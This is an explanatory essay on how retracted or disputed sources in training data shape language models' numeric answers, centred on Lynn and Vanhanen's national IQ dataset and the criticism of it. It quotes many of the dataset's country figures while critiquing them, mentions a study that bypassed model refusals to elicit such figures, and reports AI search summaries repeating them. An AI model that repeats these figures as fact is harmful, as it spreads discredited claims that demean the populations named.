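# How discredited and contested datasets in training corpora shape model estimates

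## How web text becomes a number in a model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them every day for quantities, such as how many patients a drug helps, how corrupt a country is, or what its schoolchildren score on a test. The answer is an estimate, meaning a number, rating or judgement of quantity that the model gives about the world. The estimate comes from text, most of it from the web, and not from any measurement by the model. Some of that text repeats studies that journals have withdrawn, tables that specialists dispute, or figures that somebody made up.

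### Pretraining and post-training

A model's training corpus is the text that developers train it on. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

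Training reduces the loss, which for one token is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write the pretraining objective as the average of this loss over text drawn from the corpus. Suppose a sentence about a country's score ends in "62" in 70 percent of its appearances and in "80" in the other 30 percent. A model that gives "62" the probability q and "80" the probability 1 − q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 0.7, where the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. The loss does not depend on whether 62 is true. Even if it is false, a model that gave it zero probability would have an infinite loss.

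Training might favor correct answers when the errors in the text vary, because varied errors do not reinforce each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models trained from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely matched frequencies would assign half its probability to the correct solution. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (weights) assigned it 59 percent. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct share stayed between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every model size in the main experiment. Krestnikov attributes the slight shortfall below 50 percent to the length of the answers. This was a toy setting, and one false rule of a different construction fared somewhat worse against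 the correct solutions. Still, a copied statistic resembles a consistent error much more than a random one, because every page repeats the same wrong number.

A model can also give a wrong number that has no source. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained this way will produce some falsehoods even from an error-free corpus, mostly about arbitrary facts that appear in the corpus once or not at all. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

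After pretraining, developers use example answers, ratings or rewards to shape how the model responds, a stage called post-training. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) describes one common form, in which workers rank several responses to the same prompt and the developer optimises the model towards the ones they rank highly. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training reduces some errors that models pick up from the corpus, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters are likely to recognise those errors, but probably not a mistake in an obscure national statistic. Kalai and colleagues also argue that most benchmarks reward guessing, since they give no credit for "I don't know". A post-trained model may therefore give a single confident figure even when the corpus contained several.

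### Learned and retrieved answers

Many chatbots can also search the web while they compose a reply. A learned answer comes from the model's weights alone, while a retrieved answer is one the model builds from documents fetched when the question is asked. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish training data, which changes the weights, from text supplied with a question, which does not. They add that the weights contain no links back to the documents that shaped them.

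In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tested separately how well models recall facts and how well they use facts in a supplied text. They pretrained pairs of models on the same text, but for one model in each pair they replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders. On one set of factual questions with no supporting text, the ordinary model in the three-billion-parameter pair answered 40.3 percent correctly and the placeholder model 3.8 percent. When the relevant text was supplied, the placeholder model scored slightly higher than the ordinary one, at 49.8 percent against 46.8. Evidently these are different abilities, and a model can use facts in a text while recalling very few on its own.

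The cause of a wrong figure depends on where the chatbot got it. If a chatbot gives a country's score as 62 from its weights, the error comes from the training corpus or from a guess, and a correction published today will have no effect until the developer changes the model. If it took the 62 from a search result, the error comes from the page or from the search engine that ranked it, and the corpus may not be at fault. In that case, the answer can change the same day somebody edits the page.

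A link under an answer doesn't show whether the model took the number from the linked page or from its training data. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports experiments in which models received documents that contradicted what they had learned. The models were more likely to keep their learned answer when the fact was well known than when it was obscure, so a model may still output a learned number when given a page with a different one.

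The simplest way to tell whether an answer comes from training or from a web search is to run the model offline. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, did this with three models whose weights anyone can download, asking each whether particular papers had been retracted. Without web access, such a model can only draw on what it learned in training. For a commercial chatbot, the nearest equivalent is to switch search off and ask again several times in different wordings, because answers vary from run to run.

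A further check is to compare three dates: when the source appeared, when the model's training data ends (its cut-off), and when the model answered. A source that appeared after the cut-off cannot have shaped the weights, so if its distinctive figure turns up in an answer, the model probably retrieved it. A source that appeared after the answer cannot have influenced it. A source older than the cut-off could have been in the corpus, but the dates alone don't show that it was. Thelwall kept only articles retracted before October 2023 and used models with cut-offs after June 2024, leaving about nine months in case the training data was not fully up to date. The cut-offs themselves are uncertain, and for one of the three models the date was only suspected. All three models described more than 80 percent of the retracted articles as not retracted, although there had been ample time for news of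 the retractions to reach their corpora.

Neither check identifies the document responsible. Data attribution is meant to do that, and its methods include influence functions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that these formulas estimate how a model's predictions would change if it had been trained without a given example.

### Discredited, contested and fabricated sources

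A source is discredited if a journal has retracted it or if its data failed when independent researchers re-examined them. *Nature*, for instance, retracted a paper that claimed superconductivity near everyday conditions, partly because the paper "does not accurately reflect the provenance of the investigated materials", according to the retraction notice quoted by Thelwall. A source is contested if some qualified researchers defend it and others reject it, as with the tables of average IQ by country that the psychologist Richard Lynn compiled. A source is fabricated if its content is invented, whether as fraud, hoax or test. For example, a researcher might make up a disease and describe it in bogus papers to see whether chatbots repeat it.

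People often confuse retraction with fraud. *Retractions Revisited* (2026), a study of language in fraudulent science, used two language models to sort 16,663 retraction notices by cause and a third to settle their 297 disagreements. It classified 1,540 papers, about 9 percent, as retracted for fraud. The other notices involved causes such as honest error, plagiarism, authorship disputes and publisher mistakes, or were too vague to classify. A paper retracted for plagiarism, for example, can still contain accurate numbers.

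Models can also confuse fabrication with other reasons for retraction. When Thelwall asked Google's Gemma 3 why the superconductivity paper had been retracted, its answer included "issues with data fabrication" as part of the reason. The passages he quotes from the retraction notice concern misdescribed materials and measurements and doubtful resistance data, which are serious problems but not the same as fabrication.

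A source can also move between categories. The superconductivity paper was contested while outside researchers were raising concerns with the journal, and became discredited when it was retracted. Editors have the authority to retract a journal article, but nobody has that authority over a website that ranks countries, and there may be no one to issue a notice about a dataset that circulates outside journals. Where experts continue to disagree, the corpus will contain both sides. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls the result an intra-memory conflict, in which contradictory versions of a fact in the training data can make a model's answers uncertain and unstable. By default, the people who assemble the corpus decide how much of each side to include, often without having considered the dispute.

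### From one paper to many pages

Suppose a paper publishes a table of country scores, and other researchers cite it and reuse its numbers. Someone adds the table to an encyclopedia article, where it can remain after the paper is retracted. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examines this problem. Sites that rank countries copy the numbers from the encyclopedia, perhaps without the reference, and bloggers copy them from those sites. One measurement then looks like dozens of independent confirmations, and almost none of the copies carry a notice attached to the original paper.

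Developers build many training corpora from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of it. Common Crawl's crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, which probably makes popular ranking sites more likely to be included, and its staff deliberately leave the archive largely uncurated. Developers filter it before training, but the filters behind the popular versions Baack examined mostly targeted pornography and boilerplate such as menu text, so they would not remove a page with a clean table of bad numbers.

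Models recall facts that are common in their training data better than rare ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mentioned both the main subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. As the count rose from 10 documents to 10,000, the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model rose from 25 percent to above 55. When they retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, its accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had had many such documents. The counts also correlated closely across five corpora assembled by different groups, so a figure that is common in one corpus is likely to be common in the others.

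Later retraining work, however, suggests that deleting the pages that state a bad statistic may not be enough to remove it from a model. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reran short stretches of the early training of OLMo 2, a model whose full training data is public, on edited text. Removing documents in which both halves of a fact appeared together weakened learning, but accuracy stayed at least 30 percentage points above a simple guessing baseline. Learning stopped only when they removed every document that mentioned either half. Similarly, the placeholder models of Cohen and colleagues lost almost all recall once the names were gone. *LMEnt* (2025), which followed facts through training, concluded that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns or forgets.

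### A hundred pages about one score

In this invented example, a corpus contains 100 pages about a country's score on some index. Sixty repeat a disputed figure of 62. Another 25 repeat it to criticise it but offer no alternative. Of the remaining 15, five give 74, five give 78 and five give 81.

If a model matches frequencies and every mention counts equally, the probability of 62 is (60 + 25) / 100, or 85 percent. Without the critics it would have been 60 / 75, or 80 percent. Twenty-five pages written against the figure have made it more likely to appear. The result depends on what the critics print:

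| What the 25 critical pages print | Mentions of 62 | All mentions | Probability of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the pages do not exist) | 60 | 75 | 80% |
| Only the disputed figure | 85 | 100 | 85% |
| The disputed figure and a different one | 85 | 125 | 68% |
| Only a different figure | 60 | 100 | 60% |

The mean of the 100 figures is a little over 64, but no page contains that number and this model would never output it. If the software picks the most likely answer each time, as it often does, the user sees 62 in every row of the table and none of the figures from the 15 dissenting pages.

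A criticism counts as a mention because it can still teach the model the number it disputes. For example, training on the sentence "The widely quoted score of 62 rests on one tiny sample" raises the probability of 62 after the words "score of", and the objection comes only after the number. But if critics reliably write "the debunked score of", a capable model can learn to expect 62 after that phrase and something else after a neutral one. The 85 percent figure therefore assumes that the model learns nothing from the critical wording. If the model kept critics' sentences entirely separate from plain statements, the figure would return to 80 percent.

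*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) gives some reason to worry that a model will give the higher number. The researchers further trained pretrained models on invented facts, such as that the capital of "Andoria" is "Copperton", each phrased in ten ways. Afterwards, the models gave "Copperton" nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "is". They had learned which words go together but little of what the sentences assert. The experiment shows only indirectly how critics' text affects a model, because it used a few dozen made-up facts that the training text never disputed. Researchers have since tested denials directly, and the name Negation Neglect comes from that work.

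## The national IQ dataset and the dispute over it

The national IQ figures that chatbots sometimes give go back to *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), by the British psychologist Richard Lynn and the Finnish political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. The book argued that differences in average intelligence help to explain why some countries are rich and others poor. An IQ is a score on an intelligence test, scaled so that a reference population averages 100 and about two-thirds of its members score within 15 points of that. To test their argument, Lynn and Vanhanen calculated an average IQ from test results for 81 countries and estimated one for another 104 from the figures for countries they judged similar.

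### How Lynn and Vanhanen built the figures

They collected existing studies, some of them Lynn's own, in which researchers had given intelligence tests to groups of people around the world. The most common test was Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker picks the piece that completes a pattern.

Lynn and Vanhanen then put every result on a scale with the British average at 100. Average scores in richer countries had been rising for decades, a trend called the Flynn effect, so a group that took a test long after the British comparison group would have an unfair advantage. To correct for this, they subtracted 2 points per decade for Raven's tests and 3 for the Wechsler tests, another widely used family, and added points when a group had taken the test before the British group. For example, Swiss children who took a Raven's test in 1989 scored 104 against British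 results from 1979, and the adjustment lowered their score to 102. When a country had several studies, Lynn and Vanhanen weighted them equally, regardless of sample size.

Some steps needed more judgement. They assigned an IQ of 64 to any group whose average fell below the first percentile of the British norms, which corresponds to an IQ of 65. They thought a sample from Shanghai would outscore the rest of China, so they "arbitrarily reduced it by 6 IQ points".

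For the 104 countries without data, Lynn and Vanhanen mostly averaged the figures of neighbouring countries. Afghanistan got 83, the rounded average of India's 81 and Iran's 84, and Pakistan got India's 81. For a few countries with mixed populations and no similar neighbour, such as Mauritius, they assigned a figure to each racial group and averaged these by population share. They justified the method on the grounds that neighbours with data usually had similar scores, as Argentina and Uruguay did at 96 each. But Zambia and Zimbabwe, which share a border, had measured figures of 77 and 66.

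### From the samples to the country figures

An appendix to the book lists the studies behind each measured figure. Four entries show how much some of the numbers depend on a few people:

| Country | Who took the tests | 2002 figure | Some imputed figures that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | 48 children aged 10 to 14, around 1984 | 59 | São Tomé and Príncipe, Gabon |
| Ethiopia | 250 immigrants to Israel aged 15, around 1989 | 63 | Eritrea, Djibouti, Somalia |
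| Nigeria | 86 men in 1965 and 375 children around 1973 | 67 | Niger, Benin, Togo, Cameroon |
| Barbados | 108 children aged 9 to 15, around 1984 | 78 | Bahamas, Grenada, St. Lucia, Dominica |

Equatorial Guinea's 59 is the lowest measured figure in the book. It comes from 48 children who averaged 63 on an American test, less 4 points to correct for the test's age. The appendix doesn't describe how the children were chosen. The book also used the 59 to estimate figures for two other countries. It gave São Tomé and Príncipe the same 59, and it gave Gabon 66, halfway between the figures for Equatorial Guinea and Congo (Brazzaville).

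Ethiopia's IQ estimate is based on 250 teenagers who were all living outside Ethiopia. People who emigrate can differ from those who stay, as Lynn and Vanhanen themselves argue in an earlier chapter, citing emigrants from Scotland who had averaged an IQ of 108 as children.

Nigeria's 67 is the average of two studies. One tested 86 men, who scored too low for the norm tables and received the flat 64. The other tested children, who averaged 69 after adjustment. The men's average raw score matched that of British children aged six and a half, and unfamiliarity with the puzzles seems at least as likely an explanation as low intelligence. The book's entry omits a 1981 study of 803 other Nigerians, whose average works out at about 95. Adding it with equal weight would have raised the country's figure from 67 to 76.

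Even a "measured" national IQ can rest mostly on data from other countries. Colombia counts among the 81 countries with data, but its only sample is 50 white boys from public schools in Medellín. From this sample, Lynn and Vanhanen gave white Colombians, a fifth of the population, an IQ of 95. They then assigned 89 to the three-quarters of Colombians who are Native American or mestizo, based on results from Peru, and 72 to black Colombians, based on results from Jamaica. The weighted average is 89, with four-fifths of the weight given to groups that nobody had tested in Colombia.

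### Which African samples count

The objection that the compilers left out relevant samples is more damaging than the objection that their samples were small, though the latter is easier to make. Jelte Wicherts, a Dutch psychologist and methodologist, and two colleagues reviewed the published test results for sub-Saharan Africa and found an average IQ near 80, compared with 68 in Lynn's books. Lynn and a new co-author, Gerhard Meisenberg, replied that many of the reviewed samples were unrepresentative. They kept 26 of the 44 samples, added two others and got an average of 69.

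Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010), in *The dangers of unsystematic selection methods and the representativeness of 46 samples*, checked how Lynn and Meisenberg had chosen their samples. After some correspondence, the two teams' calculated averages for the same samples correlated at .99, leaving out two samples on which they still disagreed. The gap between 69 and 80 therefore had to come from which samples each team selected.

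Wicherts and two doctoral students rated each sample on five points: random selection, planned coverage of different social groups, health, normal social status, and whether the original researchers had called it representative. The students did not know the samples' average IQs, but Wicherts did. Together the five ratings explained 6.6 percent of the variation in which samples Lynn and Meisenberg accepted, while the samples' average IQ explained 55.8 percent. The correlation between a sample's average IQ and its inclusion was −.88. Lynn and Meisenberg accepted every sample that averaged below 70 and rejected every one above 85.

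Lynn and Meisenberg also applied their stated reasons for rejecting samples unevenly. They excluded pupils at a fee-paying Nigerian school as an elite, with an average of 96, but kept two other samples from fee-paying schools, which averaged 59 and 72. They rejected a carefully drawn South African sample with an average well above 80 because it was well educated, yet accepted a convenience sample of African immigrants to Belgium who had all finished high school and who averaged 70.

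Wicherts and colleagues also pooled all 109 available samples, which covered 37,811 people, and found an average IQ of 76.5. Lowering that average to 69 would require excluding more than 25,000 of those people. Their own estimate of 80 also depends on selection, since it is a few points above the pooled average. But they had published their selection rules, and the nine samples that met at least four of the five criteria averaged about 79.

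I would not read 80 as the true intelligence of anyone, and Wicherts and colleagues didn't either.

Their main review, *A systematic literature review of the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africans* (2010), calls for more research on whether Western tests are biased against African test-takers. A companion paper, *Raven's test performance of sub-Saharan Africans*, concludes that Raven's tests are relatively weak indicators of general intelligence in these groups. The figure of 80 is an average test score, and it shows that Lynn's figure was about 12 points too low even as an average test score.

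Rebecca Sear, a professor of psychology at Brunel University of London, extends the criticism to the whole dataset. In Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, she objects that the samples for some countries contain too many rural people and too many children. The 2002 appendix partly supports her. India's figure, for instance, comes from four sets of results, all for children between 5 and 15. The tests compare children with others of the same age, so testing only children need not lower the score, but it leaves out India's adults.

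### Becker's edition and Warne's defence

Lynn and Vanhanen revised the dataset in 2006 and 2012, and in 2019 Lynn published a rebuilt version with David Becker, a researcher now at Chemnitz University of Technology. The psychologist Russell Warne, who gives the most careful defence of it, writes in *National Mean IQ Estimates* (2022) that Becker rechecked every score, dropped poorly documented samples and recorded how he had calculated each figure. The new edition has test data for 149 countries, some with only school tests, and imputed figures for 52. Each imputed figure is now an average of the three neighbours with the longest shared borders, weighted by border length, or, for islands, of the three nearest countries.

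Becker also scored each sample for quality. A sample loses points if, for example, its members took the test outside their country of birth or came from an unusually rich or poor group. In Aporia Magazine's *Can Nations Have IQs?*, a defender complains that critics singled out the weaker studies, and recalls arguing for a database that listed every study. Becker's edition answers the complaint about documentation, because a reader can now look up a country and see which samples were used for its estimate.

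Warne considers sample size "much less of a problem" than critics suggest. He calculates the margin of error as 1.96 × 15 / √n, where n is the number of people tested, so 96 people are enough for a margin of 3 points either way. Only five of the 131 countries with intelligence-test data have a wider margin. But the formula assumes random sampling. It gives a margin of less than 2 points for the 250 young Ethiopians in Israel, and would give the same margin for 250 people from anywhere. The margin therefore doesn't show whether a sample came from the wrong population, which was the main objection.

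He also found almost no correlation (−.004) between a sample's quality rating and its average IQ, so low-quality samples do not seem to lower the scores. This is useful evidence about the samples in the dataset, but it cannot address Wicherts and colleagues' objection to the exclusion of high-scoring samples, because it covers only the included ones. Wicherts told Retraction Watch that Becker had addressed some methodological problems but that his version "inherited many of the fundamental flaws" of Lynn's. Wicherts advises against using it in research until someone has rigorously validated it.

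The editions agree fairly well overall. Between the 2012 version and Becker's, a country's figure changed by 4.4 points on average. Yet 18 countries moved by 10 points or more, with Nicaragua falling by almost 24 and Haiti rising by almost 22. Barbados, whose figure in the first edition was based on 108 children, rose by nearly 12. Warne acknowledges that figures for single countries can fluctuate substantially, especially for countries with few samples or none.

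### School tests and single countries

The defenders' best evidence is that the figures correlate with results on international school tests. In 2002, Lynn and Vanhanen reported correlations of .88 with mathematics scores and .87 with science scores across 38 countries. South Africa was the only sub-Saharan African country among them, so the comparison barely tested the disputed figures. Eight of the 38 countries' IQs were also imputed.

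Warne reports a larger comparison, across 82 countries, in which Becker's averages from intelligence tests correlate at .78 with separate averages calculated from school tests. Becker's combined figures correlate at .96 with the school tests, but this is weak confirmation because the combined figures already include those tests. Heiner Rindermann, a German psychologist, produced national figures that also correlate highly with Becker's, but they are not independent confirmation either, because he based them partly on Lynn and Vanhanen's 2012 edition.

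A correlation of .78 with school results shows that the dataset is not meaningless, because random numbers would not correlate this strongly, but it does not show that any particular country's figure is right.

First, a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the figures. Suppose four countries have true averages of 100, 94, 88 and 82, and a compiler gives them 100, 90, 80 and 70. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the last figure is 12 points too low. The gap between Lynn's 68 for sub-Saharan Africa and the 80 of Wicherts and colleagues is also 12 points, so a high correlation can't settle their dispute. School results can help if somebody converts them to the IQ scale, and Wicherts and colleagues report in their main review that such conversions predict about 82 for the region.

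Second, a correlation of 0.78 leaves room for large errors for individual countries. If national figures have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12 points, the typical error in predicting one from school results is 12 × √(1 − 0.78²), or about 7.5 points, and some countries will be much further off.

Imputed figures correlate less strongly with school results. In Warne's correlation table, which uses school results compiled by other researchers, the correlation is .14 across 28 countries in one compilation and .56 across 25 in another. Both groups of countries are small, and if the scores within them are similar, that alone will lower the correlations. Still, these correlations are weak support for giving a country its neighbours' score.

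### Score differences and their causes

Warne makes clear that even a perfectly measured IQ gap between two countries would not reveal its cause. An IQ score describes how people perform now, and a difference can come from schooling, unfamiliar test materials or faults in the test, among other causes. He adds that the dataset cannot explain the differences by itself.

Lynn and Vanhanen went further in 2002, writing that national differences have "a substantial genetic basis", though they admitted that they did not know how large it was. Their arguments came from outside the dataset, mainly from claims about brain size and studies of adopted children. A blog article from LSE (2023) criticises Lynn for using the figures to promote eugenics, the idea of improving a population by controlling who has children. It adds that geneticists and anthropologists broadly agree that the groups people call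 races do not match any important genetic divisions.

Some of the book's own figures are evidence that environment affects scores. Lynn and Vanhanen estimate that British scores on Raven's test rose by about 2 points a decade between 1938 and 1979, which is much too fast for genetic change. They put West Germany at 103 and East Germany at 95, although the two had been separate countries for only a few decades. They also accept that malnutrition, disease and lack of schooling lower scores in poor countries. The country figures are not evidence of a genetic contribution, though none of this rules one out.

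### Retractions and Elsevier's review

Journals have retracted some papers that used the dataset. Warne mentions a 2020 retraction. The next came in 2024, when *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* retracted a 2010 paper that linked national IQ to infectious disease. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* quotes the notice. The editors found the criticisms of the data convincing and also considered the harm such a dataset could do. The paper's authors accepted at least some of the flaws but stood by their conclusions.

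That retraction does not prove the link with disease false. Christopher Hassall and Thomas Sherratt, who had published a related analysis in 2011, told Retraction Watch that they would ask their journal to revisit the paper. Hassall said they reached the same conclusion when they replaced the IQ figures with results from PISA, an international school test. Sherratt wanted at least a warning about the data, because readers could otherwise keep citing the 2011 paper as support for the link.

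In November 2025, *Cross-Cultural Research* retracted a 2023 paper on the supposed electromagnetic origins of gender inequality. Sear had raised concerns about it, and the publisher, Sage, arranged a new peer review because the original one had not met the journal's standards. The author agreed to the retraction. By then Sear had listed 174 studies that used the dataset and written to 18 journals, but according to Retraction Watch, only two retractions had followed, this one and the one in *Proceedings B*. She said that most of the other editors and publishers had ignored her or dismissed her concerns. One researcher with several papers on the list said anonymously that they had not known how deep the controversy was and had since stopped using the data.

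Others, including Samorodnitsky, Bird and colleagues (2024) in *Journals that published Richard Lynn's racist 'research' articles should retract them*, have called for journals to retract Lynn's own articles. Many of those articles appeared in journals owned by Elsevier, a large academic publisher. In December 2024, Elsevier said it was reviewing its papers based on the dataset. It also appointed new editors for *Intelligence*, one of the field's main journals. *The unfortunate appointment process for the editorship of the journal Intelligence* (Rindermann, 2025) recounts that most of the editorial board resigned in response. Former editors helped start a rival journal. In November 2025, Elsevier described its work with outside scientists on the dataset's flaws as "nearing completion", but by early December 2026 there was no sign of a published result.

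## National IQ figures in AI answers

The national IQ figures spread from journals to blogs and ranking sites, and in 2024 a researcher found them in the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results.

### From journals to web pages

Lynn published more than 100 papers in Elsevier's journals alone, including several versions of the dataset, according to a Guardian report cited by Retraction Watch. A site that ranks countries by IQ can therefore cite a peer-reviewed source, and to most readers it will look much like a site that ranks them by an uncontested measure such as rainfall.

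Blogs and forums also repeat the figures. A post on Astral Codex Ten that defends them gives the range in one of Lynn's papers as 60 for Malawi to 108 for Singapore. The role of encyclopedias is the least documented, since nobody seems to have traced a particular figure from an encyclopedia to a ranking site.

### The searches of October 2024

Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, was investigating the revival of scientific racism when he searched Google for the average IQs of different countries. Google showed AI Overviews above the usual links. These short summaries, which a language model writes from search results, gave average IQs of 80 for Pakistan, 45.07 for Sierra Leone and 75.2 for Kenya.

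David Gilbert reported the finding in WIRED on October 24, 2024 (Nieman Lab, *What We're Reading*, 2024). WIRED confirmed Hermansson's results and found that two other products also referred to Lynn's work when asked about national IQs: Microsoft's Copilot, which the company had integrated into its Bing search engine, and the AI search service Perplexity (People of Color in Tech, 2024).

Google and Microsoft both pointed to a shortage of good web pages. Google said that it wants Overviews to link to high-quality content but that for some queries "there may not be a lot of high quality web content". It gave the same statement for *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*, an opinion article in Scientific American. The shortage is probably real, because few people who reject Lynn's figures publish a national IQ table of their own. But it doesn't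 explain why the summary gave a number to two decimal places instead of a warning that no reliable figure exists. A critic of the dataset whom WIRED quoted said "the fault isn't with AI" but with the researchers who had accepted Lynn's work.

Google's figure of 45.07 for Sierra Leone appears to come from a later version of the dataset than Lynn and Vanhanen's 2002 book, in which the lowest measured figure was 59. McLaughlin reports in *Bad Science, Good Politics* that the current version raises every score below 60 to 60. Nepal gets 60, for example, although its studies produced scores between 40.7 and 48.3. If McLaughlin is right, Google gave a number that the current dataset no longer uses, presumably because a web page had copied an earlier version.

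A forum user tried the Sierra Leone question on Kagi, another search engine with AI summaries, and posted the result in a thread titled *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity promote debunked scientific racism in AI search results*. The summary gave an average IQ of 45.07, citing two pages, and then 91, citing two others. The figures are about 46 points apart, or three standard deviations on the IQ scale. The user blamed the top search results, which they called racist websites that look legitimate. This is one person's test, but it shows how closely such a summary can depend on the pages it retrieves.

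The WIRED evidence also concerns retrieved answers. Google's Overviews, Copilot in Bing and Perplexity all fetch web pages before they answer, and the companies' replies were about the quality of those pages. The searches show that these systems selected pages containing Lynn's figures and repeated the figures, but not what the models had learned in training. Without retrieval, the model behind Google's Overviews might have given 45.07, a different number or no number.

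Nobody appears to have repeated these searches with 2026 assistants and published the results, so it is unclear how often current products still return the figures.

### A test for learned figures

A researcher could test whether a model has learned the figures by asking it, offline, for the average IQ of every country and comparing the answers with every edition of the dataset. A base model, which has been through pretraining but not post-training, would be the best starting point because chat versions often refuse such questions. Besides the 2002 book, Warne lists versions from 2006, 2010, 2012 and 2019.

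A model's estimates could correlate highly with Lynn's figures even if the model had not learned them. His figures are generally higher for richer countries with better school results, and a model could produce the same pattern from a vague association between wealth and intelligence.

Imputed figures are more useful for tracing a model's answers to the dataset, because they came from a rule rather than from tests. Another researcher would be unlikely to arrive independently at figures such as Lynn and Vanhanen's 66 for Gabon or 59 for São Tomé and Príncipe. If an offline model gives many such figures exactly, it probably learned them from the dataset or a copy.

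Some exact matches would still happen by luck. Suppose a model guesses from a country's region, and its guesses differ from the imputed figures by a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance that a guess matches the imputed whole number is about 1 / (5 × √(2π)), or 8 percent. That gives about 8 matches among the 104 countries whose figures were imputed in 2002. Forty matches would be very hard to explain by luck, even though a model's errors for neighbouring countries are likely to be similar.

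A near match to a dataset's figure is weaker evidence that a model learned it than an exact match is, because averaging neighbouring countries is often a reasonable way to guess. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared language models with a survey of attitudes in 30 European countries. A simple average of neighbouring countries came closer to the survey's national levels than the models did under any condition tested. A model that gives Pakistan roughly the same IQ as India could therefore come close to Lynn and Vanhanen's imputed figure without having learned it.

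Another check is to ask about countries whose figures changed a lot between editions. In the 2019 edition, Haiti's figure was much higher than before and Nicaragua's was much lower. A model that gave both 2019 figures would probably have drawn on that edition, since a stereotype based on wealth would give Haiti, the poorest country in the Americas, a low score.

The three main explanations for a model's country estimates predict different patterns:

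| Explanation | Pattern to expect in offline answers |
|---|---|
| The dataset | Exact figures from one edition, including imputed ones and extreme ones such as 45.07 |
| A general stereotype | Scores that follow national wealth, and a similar ranking for unrelated traits such as likability |
| Thin data | Scores that differ too little between countries, with the largest errors where there is little text online |

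No published study appears to have compared a model's answers with the editions in this way. In the closest study, *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three small open models for each country's average IQ, along with other sensitive questions, using prompts that bypassed the models' refusals. They then gave each model a harmless sentence stating only that a document described a particular country, and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) predicted the IQ figures the models had given, with correlations above 0.8.

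Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models and applied them to the chat versions. For countries, these worked about as well as probes trained on the chat versions. This suggests that the associations behind the figures formed in pretraining, and that post-training mostly taught the models not to express them. The result doesn't show that the figures come from Lynn. The probes predicted each model's own answers, not true values, which Shrivastava and Holtzman say they neither have nor endorse. A model that had learned only a stereotype about rich and poor countries could produce the same correlation. Comparing the models' answers with Lynn's tables would be an easy next step.

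### Stereotype, dataset or thin data

Other studies that asked models to rate or compare places give indirect evidence about where the models' estimates come from. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, tested five models that are now several generations old. They gave each model the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9, including one for the average intelligence of residents.

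The models tended to give higher intelligence ratings to places where more infants survive, which Manvi and colleagues used as a measure of living conditions. The rank correlation was 0.67 for Gemini Pro, 0.65 for Mixtral 8x7B, 0.62 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 0.22 for GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 Turbo's correlation rose to 0.59 when Manvi and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to each possible first digit instead of only its most likely rating, so a pattern can be much weaker in a model's visible answers than in its probabilities.

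A general stereotype explains most of this. Residents of poorer places also tended to get lower ratings for likability, morality and work ethic, and the models had no well-known dataset of national likability to copy. But intelligence had the strongest correlation of the five personal traits in Gemini Pro, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlations for the other four were between 0.45 and 0.50. IQ tables may have contributed to the difference, as may ordinary schooling statistics. Manvi and colleagues did not compare the ratings with Lynn's figures.

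*The silicon gaze*, an audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham, gives better evidence against the dataset as the main source. The University of Oxford, where two of them work, described the audit in *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026). Between March and May 2025, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions, each requiring it to choose between two places. To rank 197 countries by how smart their people are, they asked about every pair in both orders, which took 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions. A country gained a point when the model chose it both times and lost one when the model chose the other country both times.

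The model ranked high-income countries in the top group and most African countries in the lowest, with Chad last. The top group also included India, although Lynn and Vanhanen had given it an IQ of 81 in 2002, 19 points below Britain. A model that followed their table would not have ranked India so high. Chad's position doesn't match the 2002 book either, where Equatorial Guinea had the lowest measured figure. The model also ranked much of sub-Saharan Africa poorly when asked which country has better bread.

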